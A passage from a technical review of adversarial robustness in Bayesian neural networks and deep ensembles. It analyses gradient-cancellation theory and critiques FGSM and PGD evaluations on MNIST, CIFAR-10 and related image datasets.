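The offset h has dropped out. With a kernel that depends only on the dot product, the mean prediction is therefore the same at every distance from the line. For instance, the kernel x · x′ + (x · x′)², given enough noiseless data, produces the mean

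m(x) = 0.05(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ + x₂)

which depends only on the sum of the inputs. Now replace the squared dot product with the product of the squared lengths, |x|²|x′|². The new mean is

m(x) = 0.1(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂)

The two means agree everywhere on the line, but away from it they differ:

| Offset h from (1, 1) | Mean, dot product only | Mean, length included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
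| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.798 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The second mean changes by 0.2h² at an offset of h from the line, so it is flat only to first order. If the sign of the output decided the class, an offset of 2 would reach the decision boundary. FGSM finds no slope off the line at the starting point, but PGD could find one if it began slightly off the line, where the slope is 0.4h. Infinitely wide networks have kernels that depend on length, so the theorem guarantees them flatness only at the surface itself.

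Individual members aren't flat even there. For example, a member with weights (1, −2) and one with weights (−2, 1) both fit the linear part of the target, −x₁, perfectly on the line. Both output −1.0 at (1, 1), but at (1.2, 0.8) they output −0.4 and −1.6, and only their average stays at −1.0.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theory on this problem with a network of 512 hidden units, trained once with HMC and once in the ordinary way. At points on the line, the HMC network's average slope perpendicular to the line was close to zero, while the ordinary network's slope often was not. In a further comparison at 70 points on the line, the HMC networks' perpendicular slopes shrank as the networks got wider, while the slopes along the line stayed about the same. The ordinary networks' perpendicular slopes were also smaller in wider networks, but still much larger than those of the HMC networks.

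### From a zero slope to robustness

The theorem concerns the average over the whole posterior, but a real model averages a limited number of members. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the variance of the slopes doesn't vanish. If the members' slopes for one pixel have standard deviation τ, the mean of S slopes is typically about τ/√S in size. FGSM still takes a full step however small this leftover slope is.

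The attack's success depends on whether the model draws new members for each prediction. If it does, and the true average slope is zero, the gradient signs the attacker computes are unrelated to the members that make the prediction, so FGSM does no better than random noise.

If the model keeps a fixed set of members, the attacker can compute their leftover slope exactly. Suppose 600 pixels have independent slopes with τ = 0.1, the score is roughly linear and ε = 0.1. FGSM then lowers the score of a single network by about 4.8, enough to reduce a probability from 0.99 to 0.45. With five fixed members the drop is 2.1 and the probability falls to 0.92. With 100 the drop is 0.48 and the probability stays at 0.98. Averaging helps in this calculation, but the drop shrinks only with the square root of the number of members.

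Carbone and colleagues warn, however, that the average gradient in a finite network may be tiny and still have a meaningful sign. They therefore included perturbations with random signs as a control in their image experiments.

Whether a very small loss gradient indicates robustness depends on its cause. If the output itself is nearly flat around the input, a full step does little harm unless the output curves within the attack radius. But the loss gradient also shrinks when the model is very confident, as with the large logits above. The output can then still be steep, and a step in the right direction does as much harm as it would if the loss gradient were large. Plots of shrinking loss gradients can't distinguish these two cases.

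Neither the 2020 argument nor the later proof covers moves along the data surface. The 2020 argument excludes them by assuming zero loss everywhere on the surface. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied a task where such moves are possible, telling apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. It traced the models' vulnerability to their small remaining classification error, and every real classifier has some error. FGSM can also move partly along the surface when the gradient is at right angles to it, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. For example, if the data lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, a gradient at right angles to the line points along (2, −1). Its signs are (1, −1), and a step in that direction goes partly along the line.

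Real data lie fairly close to a linear subspace, but not exactly on one. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 216 do so in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. The remaining 5% lies outside those directions, and the data may also curve.

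Curvature can undo the cancellation completely. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the kernel is the dot product, the mean prediction is a linear function. It therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, and its slope perpendicular to the circle equals the prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues don't prove that gradients approximately cancel on curved surfaces, but they reasonably expect it when only nearby training points influence a prediction, because a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat.

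The theorem also assumes the true posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues say that variational inference may still protect a model, depending on the quality of the approximation, but they offer no guarantee. HMC gives a better approximation, yet Feng and colleagues later found that networks trained with it were highly susceptible to attack.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) draw a less favourable conclusion from the same fact, that weights the data can't constrain keep their prior distribution. In MNIST, some pixels are black in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to them always multiply zero, so a posterior sample contains random values for those weights. If noise brightens such a pixel, each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result on. An ordinary network trained with a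 penalty on large weights avoids this because the penalty drives the unused weights to zero.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training data vary least. The HMC average lost accuracy, while the ordinary network's accuracy barely changed. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two did about equally well.

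This result is compatible with a zero average slope at the surface, since the theorem doesn't cover points further from the surface and the noise can be much larger than a typical attack. But it weakens the case that Bayesian averaging is the source of robustness. On the line x₁ = x₂, an ordinary linear model with a penalty on large weights would fit −x₁ with the weights (−0.5, −0.5). Its slope perpendicular to the line is exactly zero, even though the model uses no averaging and has no leftover variance.

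### Bootstrap ensembles and random starts

In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on its own random resample of the training data. Carbone and colleagues expect this to give no protection, and they cite an earlier experiment that supports their view. The members' gradients can cancel only if the members differ off the data surface, but resampling makes them differ along it, because every resampled image still lies on the surface.

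The argument holds for resampling alone, but a deep ensemble gets its variety from random starting weights. Whether its members' gradients cancel depends on how training changes those weights.

Melamed and colleagues analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained on images that lie in a linear subspace, with only the first-layer weights changing. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to a unit's weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

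For a single network this is bad news. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of dimensions off the subspace, m the number of hidden units and k the number of units active on the image. With high probability, the part of the output's gradient that points off the subspace has length at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the units are active and 80% of the dimensions lie off the subspace, this is 0.45. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a small change off the subspace flips the predicted class.

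The same result implies cancellation in an ensemble. If we reverse the part of any starting weights that points off the subspace, the new start is equally probable, goes through the same training and fits the data identically, but has the opposite slope off the subspace. The 2020 argument depended on such equally probable pairs but didn't establish that they exist. Here they exist for networks of any width, without a posterior.

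So in this setting the objection to bootstrap ensembles doesn't apply to deep ensembles, or to bootstrap ensembles whose members also have different random starts. The practical limit is the number of members. Five networks reduce the typical slope only by a factor of √5, about 2.2, and a white-box attacker can compute the slope that remains.

A penalty on large weights shrinks the off-subspace weights by a constant factor at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of them, less than 1% remains after 50,000 steps. Each member then has almost no slope off the subspace, so there is little left to cancel. Izmailov and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why deep ensembles coped better than HMC with noisy images.

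This reasoning and the Bayesian theorem share a weakness because both assume that the data lie on a flat surface. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved surfaces open. Still, the theory gives no clear reason to expect a Bayesian network to resist FGSM where a large deep ensemble would fail.

### Conditions that rule out confident errors

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give an argument that doesn't involve gradients. They require a model to be certain and correct on every training image and on every label-preserving transformation of it, such as a small shift. By continuity, the model stays confident and correct in a small ball around each of these images. They also require the model's uncertainty to exceed a threshold everywhere outside the balls. The model is therefore either correct or unsure on any input.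 Since Gal and Smith count only confident errors as adversarial examples, the model has none. This definition is more lenient than accuracy under attack, which also counts unsure errors. The argument relies mostly on the uncertainty requirement, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove that any such model exists.

To see how closely a real model matches the theory, Gal and Smith generated a simplified set of digit images and attacked an HMC network with an iterative gradient method. At a radius of 0.1, the attack changed 14% of the network's labels, and random noise changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and noise changed 3%. However, the attack computed each gradient from a single new posterior sample, which usually makes it weaker. Monte Carlo dropout estimated uncertainty less well than HMC. On MNIST it had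 "holes", regions far from the training data where it was confident and HMC was not. Averaging several dropout networks with different random initializations filled some of these holes.

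## Experiments that attacked the two kinds of model separately

If the members' gradients partly cancel, a model that averages many networks should classify more attacked images correctly than a single network. Several teams tested this from 2017 onwards, and most found that averaging helped. But each team compared either Bayesian networks or ensembles with an ordinary network, so the results don't show which kind of averaging works better. How much averaging helped also depended heavily on which model's gradient the attack used.

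### Dropout, flows and evidence

Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty. Its objective penalises the fitted distribution for covering weights that the posterior rules out, but not for missing weights that the posterior allows. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, proposed a family of training losses to correct this in dropout networks. Suppose K dropout samples give the true class the probabilities p₁ to p_K. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for that image is

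−(1/α) log( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ^α )

As α approaches 0, this becomes the members' average loss, which ordinary dropout training minimises. At α = 1, it is the loss of the averaged prediction, which FGSM should increase when it attacks an averaging model.

Li and Gal attacked three dropout networks, with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1, and an ordinary network of the same architecture. All four had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified MNIST digits, and the dropout networks averaged ten samples per prediction. The attack used FGSM steps from 0 to 0.5 to lower the probability of the class the model ranked first. The dropout networks were more accurate under attack than the ordinary network, especially the one with α = 1. They were also less confident when wrong, and their entropy kept rising with the size of the step. At a step of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently misclassified a digit that still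 looked like a 7.

In a second test, Li and Gal tried to make the networks classify images of the digits 1 to 9 as 0, using repeated steps of 0.01. The dropout networks again resisted the attack better, and their predictions were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps. When a dropout network did confidently classify an image as a 0, the image had come to look like a 0, which is possible because 40 steps can change a pixel by as much as 0.4.

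Li and Gal trained the ordinary network by maximum likelihood, without dropout, so the dropout networks' advantage could come from averaging predictions or from the effect of dropout during training. Testing one of the dropout networks with dropout switched off at prediction time would have separated the two causes. Li and Gal presented the experiment as a demonstration of their uncertainty estimates and wrote that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

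To improve uncertainty estimates, Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, multiplied the means of the usual Gaussian distributions over weights by random factors. They shaped the distribution of those factors with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions. The resulting distribution over weights can have several peaks, and its weights can vary together.

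Louizos and Welling attacked their flow network, a dropout network, two variational networks with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and an ordinary network with a penalty on large weights. All used LeNet, a small convolutional architecture, and the Bayesian ones averaged predictions over 100 samples. They plotted accuracy and entropy against the FGSM radius on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

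On MNIST, the accuracy and entropy curves gave opposite rankings. The dropout network had the best accuracy under attack, but it stayed overconfident, giving its top class an average probability above 0.7. The flow network's accuracy fell close to chance almost immediately, while its entropy rose nearly to the maximum. On the CIFAR-10 classes, every method was overconfident. Louizos and Welling suspected that the larger number of inputs per image made attacked images harder to recognise as unusual.

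Neither MNIST ranking is reliable. FGSM can fail against a very confident network because the gradients are tiny or zero, which may account for some of the dropout network's accuracy. The flow network's high entropy was measured under a one-step attack that was not designed to produce confident errors. The plots do show that accuracy and uncertainty under attack can rank the networks differently, which a table of accuracies alone would not reveal.

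Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, repeated this design with a model that does no averaging at all. An evidential network is a single network that outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are

pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S and u = K/S, where S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

If a model with ten classes assigns 40 units of evidence to one class and none to the others, S is 50, that class gets a probability of 0.82, and the uncertainty is 0.2. If it assigns no evidence to any class, every probability is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises evidence for the others.

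Sensoy and colleagues computed FGSM images from each model's own weights. Dropout again had the highest accuracy on MNIST and high confidence in its errors. The evidential network was very uncertain when it was wrong, both on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 classes, where the other models were overconfident.

This uncertainty may partly result from how FGSM interacts with the output layer. Sensoy and colleagues keep the evidence non-negative by replacing negative scores with zero. If a class has a negative score, a tiny change to the image leaves its evidence at zero, so the gradient doesn't show how to raise it. When a clean image has evidence only for the true class, FGSM can therefore only try to lower that evidence. If it succeeds, the model may have little evidence for any class, and it then reports high uncertainty. An attack that used the scores before negative values were replaced might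 find confident errors that FGSM misses.

The two papers' agreement about dropout is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the second set of results is probably not fully independent of the first. The clean accuracies that Sensoy and colleagues report for the six rival models match those of Louizos and Welling to the last digit on both datasets, even though the two papers list opposite halves of CIFAR-10 as the training classes.

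Both teams trained deep ensembles and used them in their other uncertainty tests, but not in the attack test. Their ensembles had been trained with the recipe's optional FGSM images (Louizos and Welling used radii of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10), and Sensoy and colleagues explained that including such an ensemble would be unfair. That was a sensible reason to exclude those ensembles, but one without the extra training would have been a fair competitor, and neither team tested one. Dropout's lead in both papers is therefore only over other Bayesian methods, an evidential network and a single ordinary network.

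### Ten networks and two gradients

*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) tested ensembles as a defence in their own right. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities predicted by ten convolutional networks with different random starting weights. In one kind of ensemble, the networks differed only in those weights. In the others, the networks also had slightly different architectures, were trained on bootstrap resamples of the data, or were trained on images with a little Gaussian noise.

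Strauss and colleagues used FGSM at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. They also used the basic iterative method, a version of PGD that starts from the original image, with eight steps and smaller radii of 0.2 and 0.02. They ran each attack on the ensembles twice, once with the gradient of a single member and once with the mean of the members' gradients. Neither is the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. For the ensembles whose members differed only in their random starts, accuracy under attack was as follows:

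| Data and attack | Single network | Ensemble, one member's gradient | Ensemble, mean of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM at 0.3 | 37.9% | 61.0% | 45.2% |
| MNIST, iterative at 0.2 | 9.1% | 65.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 17.8% | 45.4% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative at 0.02 | 11.9% | 52.3% | 68.3% |

In the FGSM rows, as expected, an attack on one member of the ensemble transfers only partly to the other nine, and an attack that uses all ten does more damage. The ensemble's lead over a single network on MNIST shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7 when the attacker uses all ten members.

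The order reverses in the rows for iterative attacks. An attacker who uses all ten members does much worse than one who uses a single member, for all four kinds of ensemble and on both datasets. Strauss and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the members' gradients point towards different local maxima and block each other.

The mean gradient's bias towards members that are already wrong supports this explanation, because after a few steps the attack keeps targeting members it has already fooled. The step size weakens the attack further. Eight steps of 0.025 add up to exactly the radius of 0.2, so a pixel reaches the full radius only if its gradient has the same sign in all eight steps. If the sign flips once, the pixel ends up 0.15 from where it started.

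Whatever the cause, the ensemble's robust accuracy on MNIST is at most 65.2%, not 88.8%, because the single-member attack left only 65.2% at the same radius. The mean-gradient attack therefore overstated robustness by at least 23.6 percentage points on MNIST and at least 16 on CIFAR-10. A team that reported only the mean-gradient attack, which sounds more thorough, would have concluded that an ensemble of ten ordinary networks is nearly robust on MNIST.

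Carbone and colleagues expected bootstrap resampling to give no protection, but under FGSM with the mean gradient, the ensemble with resampling had 57.2% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 45.2% for random starts alone. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only about 3 points. Strauss and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the MNIST gap could be partly due to chance. A weak attack might also favour one ensemble over another.

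On MNIST, training with noise helped more than averaging. A single network trained with noise kept 55.9% accuracy under FGSM, more than the ten-network ensemble trained without it. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered a single network's clean accuracy from 79.8% to 71.6%, and the ensemble without noise did slightly better under attack than the single network with it. The experiment shows that ensembles resist these particular attacks better than their single members do, but the size of that advantage is more believable in the FGSM results than in the iterative ones.

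### Images made against a different network

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used a larger architecture, VGG-16, and data closer to real applications. The two datasets were GTSRB, which has photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and PlanesNet, which has satellite images with or without an aircraft. They compared an ordinary network with six variational ones, two with random weights throughout and four with random weights only in the final classifying layers. They repeated the procedure five times.

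Pang and colleagues computed all the attacked images on the ordinary network and then gave the same images to the Bayesian networks. For the Bayesian networks this is a transfer attack, in which the attacker never uses the gradient of the model under test. Their tables list FGSM and PGD as white-box attacks, which is correct only for the ordinary network. The abstract mentions that the attacks came from a deterministic network, but a reader who goes straight to the tables could easily miss this.

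| Data and radius | Ordinary, FGSM | Bayesian, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | Bayesian, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 0.10 | 28.8% | 53.4–60.0% | 2.4% | 73.1–78.8% |
| GTSRB, 0.15 | 28.3% | 39.9–42.8% | 2.4% | 67.4–73.3% |
| PlanesNet, 0.10 | 45.4% | 55.8–62.8% | 1.8% | 20.7–28.4% |
| PlanesNet, 0.15 | 51.0% | 56.2–65.4% | 1.8% | 16.7–24.8% |

On the traffic signs, PGD hurt the Bayesian networks much less than FGSM did, probably because the PGD images were too specialised to the ordinary network to work well on others. PGD also changed the images less, with an average largest change of 0.056 at the smaller radius, compared with 0.071 for FGSM. In a white-box test, a weaker effect from PGD would be a warning sign of gradient masking.

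The experiments lacked a control, which should have been a second ordinary network trained from a different random start. That network would probably also have classified many of these images correctly, because attacks lose some of their effect on networks other than the one used to create them. Without that control, the tables can't show that the Bayesian networks' advantage has anything to do with Bayesian inference.

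The Bayesian networks did worse on PlanesNet, classifying only about a quarter of the PGD images correctly at a radius of 0.10, even though the dataset has only two classes. The attacker had made these images without using the Bayesian networks' gradients. A white-box attacker could do at least as much damage, since they could use the same images.

The ordinary network's own results are also useful, because the attack on it was a proper white-box one. At a radius of 0.15 on PlanesNet, its accuracy was 51.0% under FGSM and 1.8% under PGD. Its accuracy under FGSM was higher than at the smaller radius, which suggests that the single step was overshooting. A test with FGSM alone would have made this network look moderately robust.

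### A large ensemble and its student

The Bayesian networks discussed so far used dropout or variational inference, which approximate the posterior crudely. In *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020) instead sampled weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes training steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. With suitable step sizes and noise, the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one solution. Vadera and colleagues ran a million steps and kept every hundredth set of weights after an initial period, which gave them enough for ensembles of thousands of networks.

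Running thousands of networks for each prediction is slow, so the comparison also included a shortcut called Bayesian Dark Knowledge, which trains one "student" network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions on training images with a little noise added. The third model was an ordinary network. All three used the same small convolutional architecture for a given dataset.

The attacks were FGSM and 40-step PGD, with radii from 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST and from 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Vadera and colleagues reported the share of correctly classified images that each attack changed to a wrong class. This measure removes differences in clean accuracy, so one can't compare it directly with accuracy under attack. The large ensembles were much harder to fool than the ordinary network, and became more robust as they grew. The students were only slightly harder to fool. Adding more noise during their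 training helped a little but lowered their clean accuracy.

Vadera and colleagues described their attack as extremely strong because the attacker had access to every member of the ensemble. But they too used the mean of the members' loss gradients, although their ensemble averages probabilities. It is hard to tell how much this weakened the attack, because samples from one Langevin run may be so similar that the choice of gradient matters little.

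They chose the mean partly to save memory, since the attacker can load one network at a time and keep a running total. The correct attack needs no more memory, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each component of the gradient. The attacker can add up the gradients of the true class's probability, ∇pₛ, and reverse the sign of the total.

The gap between ensemble and student has two possible explanations. Vadera and colleagues concluded that the ensemble gets its robustness from its behaviour away from the training data, which the student fails to copy. Alternatively, the ensemble may be less robust than it looked, because the attack on it used the wrong gradient. The attacker has the student's exact gradient, since the student is a single network. Running the student's attacked images through the ensemble would help to decide between these explanations. If many of the images fooled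 the ensemble, the original attack must have missed them.

### Small radii and a thousand networks

Bortolussi and colleagues ran the largest set of image experiments in this group alongside their proof about cancelling gradients. In the main comparison, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units in three ways: ordinary training, variational inference and HMC. They attacked it with FGSM, PGD (15 steps) and the method of Carlini and Wagner, another iterative gradient attack. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of the standard value, and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, half the standard value. For each image, they averaged the loss gradients of 50 posterior samples.

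| Data and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

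These are the most favourable results for the theory. HMC, the method closest to the true posterior, did best and variational inference came second, on both datasets and under all three attacks. The iterative attacks did hardly more damage to the HMC network than FGSM did, which could mean either that the network was robust or that its gradient was useless to the attacks. Feng and colleagues later re-examined these experiments, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected errors in the code.

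Even with a perfect attack, the comparison would not rule out the alternative explanation that the HMC network simply learned a smoother function that fits the data less closely. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 7 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, a large gap for such an easy dataset. A natural control would be an ordinary network with a penalty on large weights strong enough to lower its clean accuracy to about 91%.

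Bortolussi and colleagues also measured the average loss gradient on 250 test images from each dataset, using larger networks. The gradient shrank as they averaged more posterior samples, faster and further for HMC than for variational inference. This is only weak support for the theory, because the gradient would shrink somewhat for any large ensemble whose members disagree, and high confidence also makes loss gradients small.

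Bortolussi and colleagues then trained more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with different settings and compared them with ordinary networks of the same architectures. Among the HMC networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more robust to FGSM, as did the wider ones. Among accurate ordinary networks, higher accuracy was associated with lower robustness, and variational networks showed a weaker form of the same trade-off. The researchers suggested that variational inference often gives too narrow a posterior, so these networks behave much like ordinary ones.

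For each image in this experiment, Bortolussi and colleagues measured the largest change that the attack caused in any class probability, then averaged these changes over the test images. This score can rank models differently from accuracy under attack. With two classes, an attack that lowers the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.69 changes it by 0.30 but causes no error, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40 changes it by only 0.15 but causes an error. Models with low confidence therefore tend to look better on this score than on accuracy.

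Bortolussi and colleagues also used a different attack strength for each of the three training methods, matching it to the method's average robustness. The plots can therefore show trends within a method, such as the effect of width, but not how robust an HMC network is compared with an ordinary one. The trends are consistent with the theory, which becomes more accurate as networks get wider and fit the data better. Another possible explanation is that the better HMC networks were more confident and gave FGSM a less useful gradient.

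To check whether robustness depended on the attacker's use of gradients, Bortolussi and colleagues ran ZOO on the most accurate networks. They chose this attack because it had worked against networks with masked gradients. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the prediction changes, without computing it from the weights. It did less damage to the Bayesian networks than to the ordinary ones, and least to those trained with HMC.

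ZOO estimates the slope of the loss by comparing predictions at nearby pixel values, so it is not fully independent of the gradient even though it is called "gradient-free". If the model is so confident that the loss rounds to a constant, both the gradient and ZOO's estimate of it are zero. Random predictions also make the estimate noisy. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and the attacker compares predictions 0.0001 to either side of the original pixel value. The loss should then differ by 0.00002. If drawing new weights for every query alone changes the loss by 0.01, the noise is 500 times as large as the signal. Fixing the sampled weights for the whole attack would remove this noise. Trying images made against other networks would be a more independent check, because it doesn't require estimating the model's own slope.

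## Experiments that attacked both side by side

Few experiments have tested a Bayesian network and an ensemble against the same attack. Some teams, such as Louizos and Welling, had both kinds of model but didn't compare them. The two most useful comparisons are a small table from 2020 and a larger pair of tables in work on a different kind of network. Their results differ on which kind of model does better.

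### A hundred networks against a variational one

In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Carbone and colleagues compared an ordinary network, a deep ensemble of 100 networks and a Bayesian network trained with variational inference. They attacked 1,000 MNIST test images using the main paper's set-up of 15 steps of PGD with a radius of 0.1, a third of the standard radius.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
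|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.69% | 21.19% | 1.45% |
| Deep ensemble, 100 networks | 99.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Variational network | 96.1% | 90.0% | 89.8% |

Carbone repeats the table in a doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks*, and concludes that averaging networks with different random starts is not enough to make a model robust.

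That conclusion is hard to dispute for this ensemble, because its robust accuracy at this radius is at most 0.3%, whichever gradient the attacker followed. The variational network's 89.8% is also only an upper limit, so its true robust accuracy could be much lower.

There is good reason to distrust the variational network's result, because 15 steps of PGD caused only two more errors per thousand images than FGSM's single step. On the other two models, the extra steps removed almost all the accuracy that remained after FGSM. Either the variational network's loss is so close to linear that one step is already the best attack, or its gradient gave PGD no useful direction, which would be gradient masking.

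The main paper has a control that helps to choose between these explanations. Carbone and colleagues also moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and tested 500 images per model:

| Data and model | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |

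On the variational MNIST network, perturbing images along the gradient fooled the model on only ten more images than adding noise with randomly chosen signs. On the other three models, the random noise was more damaging than either attack. On the variational Fashion-MNIST network, random noise was the strongest of the three and PGD the weakest, the reverse of the expected order.

Carbone and colleagues see this as confirmation that the gradients vanish, making the attacks ineffective. The attacks were clearly ineffective, but that doesn't make the models robust. Random noise caused errors that PGD didn't, so the Fashion-MNIST network's robust accuracy is at most 74.4%, not 91.6%.

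The ranking in the first table is also surprising given the theory. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles' predictions are closer to those of HMC than variational networks' predictions are. If averaging over the true posterior protects a model, a large ensemble should therefore get at least some of the benefit. In the table, the ensemble got none, while the variational network appeared to get nearly all of it despite being the cruder approximation.

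The ensemble's failure is easier to explain. The earlier calculation, in which averaging 100 members cut the typical slope by a factor of ten, assumed that the members' slopes were independent. Suppose instead that each member's slope for a pixel has mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that any two members' slopes have correlation ρ. The average over S members then has a typical size of

τ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/S )

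With 100 members, this is 0.1τ if ρ = 0, 0.46τ if ρ = 0.2 and 0.71τ if ρ = 0.5. Adding members can never bring it below τ√ρ. Networks trained on the same images of digits probably use many of the same features to recognize a 7, and an attacker can exploit any features they share.

The result also fits the suspicion that the mean-gradient attack by Strauss and colleagues got stuck. That attack left ten networks with 88.8% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.2, while this one left a hundred networks with 0.3% at a radius of 0.1. The architectures also differed, though, so the gap may not be due to the attacks alone.

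With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the ordinary network and the ensemble are tied under FGSM. The table gives the ordinary network's figures to two decimal places, which a count out of 1,000 can't produce, so they may come from the full test set of 10,000. Neither issue could account for a gap of 70 points.

Carbone and colleagues could have learned much more, with little extra work, by testing the variational network on the PGD images that had fooled 100 networks averaged together almost every time. If it had classified most of them correctly, the 90% figure would be far more convincing.

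Bortolussi and colleagues later attacked a variational network with a different architecture at the same radius, and it did much worse than this one. When Feng and colleagues re-ran such tests with corrected code, the advantage over an ordinary network disappeared.

Carbone's negative finding on ensembles also applies only to members that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The same thesis proposes an ensemble in which each member sees the images through its own random projection, a random linear map into a space with fewer dimensions. The model averages these members' predictions with those of a network trained on the original images. Carbone found that this ensemble resisted attacks better than an ordinary network. Forcing the members to use different information is one way to lower the correlation ρ, though this kind of ensemble needs testing against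 a well-designed attack as much as any other.

### What "Bayesian" and "ensemble" mean in the larger comparison

In *Random-Set Neural Networks*, Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) propose a single network that can assign belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to individual classes. They attacked this network, an ordinary network, one model labelled "Bayesian" and one labelled "ensemble". Manchingal's thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the results.

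The Bayesian model is a Laplace-bridge network, which is related to the Laplace approximation. The Laplace bridge converts a Gaussian distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Manchingal and colleagues draw several samples from the model's posterior and average them. The model uses neither variational inference nor HMC, so its results are weak evidence about the variational network in the 2020 table.

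The "ensemble" label is more misleading, because the model is an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index along with the image and can give a different prediction for each index. A deep ensemble is a special case in which the index selects a member, but a single network with a small random add-on also qualifies. Manchingal and colleagues describe theirs as "3 ensembles", but its timings suggest that it is not just three separately trained networks. Training it took 712 minutes, whereas one ordinary network took 85 and three would have taken about 256. One prediction took 3.1 milliseconds, less than the 5.7 that three ordinary networks would need one after another.

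The study tested a five-member deep ensemble on clean accuracy and unfamiliar images but left it out of the attack tables, possibly because prediction was slow. Manchingal and colleagues report 13 seconds per prediction for this ensemble, so a single pass through 10,000 test images would take a day and a half. Five networks that each take 1.9 milliseconds should need about 10 milliseconds, so something other than the number of members must have slowed it down. The attack tables also omit a variational model that places its distribution over functions instead of weights.

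Both ensemble-type models also average the members' raw scores instead of their probabilities.

### An order that reverses

All the models used ResNet50, a deep convolutional network, and were trained from scratch for 200 epochs. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent.

| Data and radius | Ordinary, FGSM | Laplace-bridge, FGSM | Epistemic, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | Laplace-bridge, PGD | Epistemic, PGD |
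|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.005 | 98.25 | 99.07 | 98.56 | 98.90 | 99.35 | 98.43 |
| MNIST, 0.01 | 94.82 | 98.64 | 92.98 | 55.44 | 99.01 | 78.09 |
| MNIST, 0.02 | 72.62 | 97.15 | 51.51 | 14.03 | 33.67 | 20.64 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 49.75 | 80.51 | 35.04 | 8.11 | 16.35 | 9.94 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 38.08 | 47.65 | 27.03 | 6.58 | 13.64 | 3.78 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 32.43 | 34.25 | 9.47 | 6.58 | 13.64 | 0.93 |
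| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 41.54 | 23.95 | 62.29 | 23.82 | 6.28 | 33.95 |
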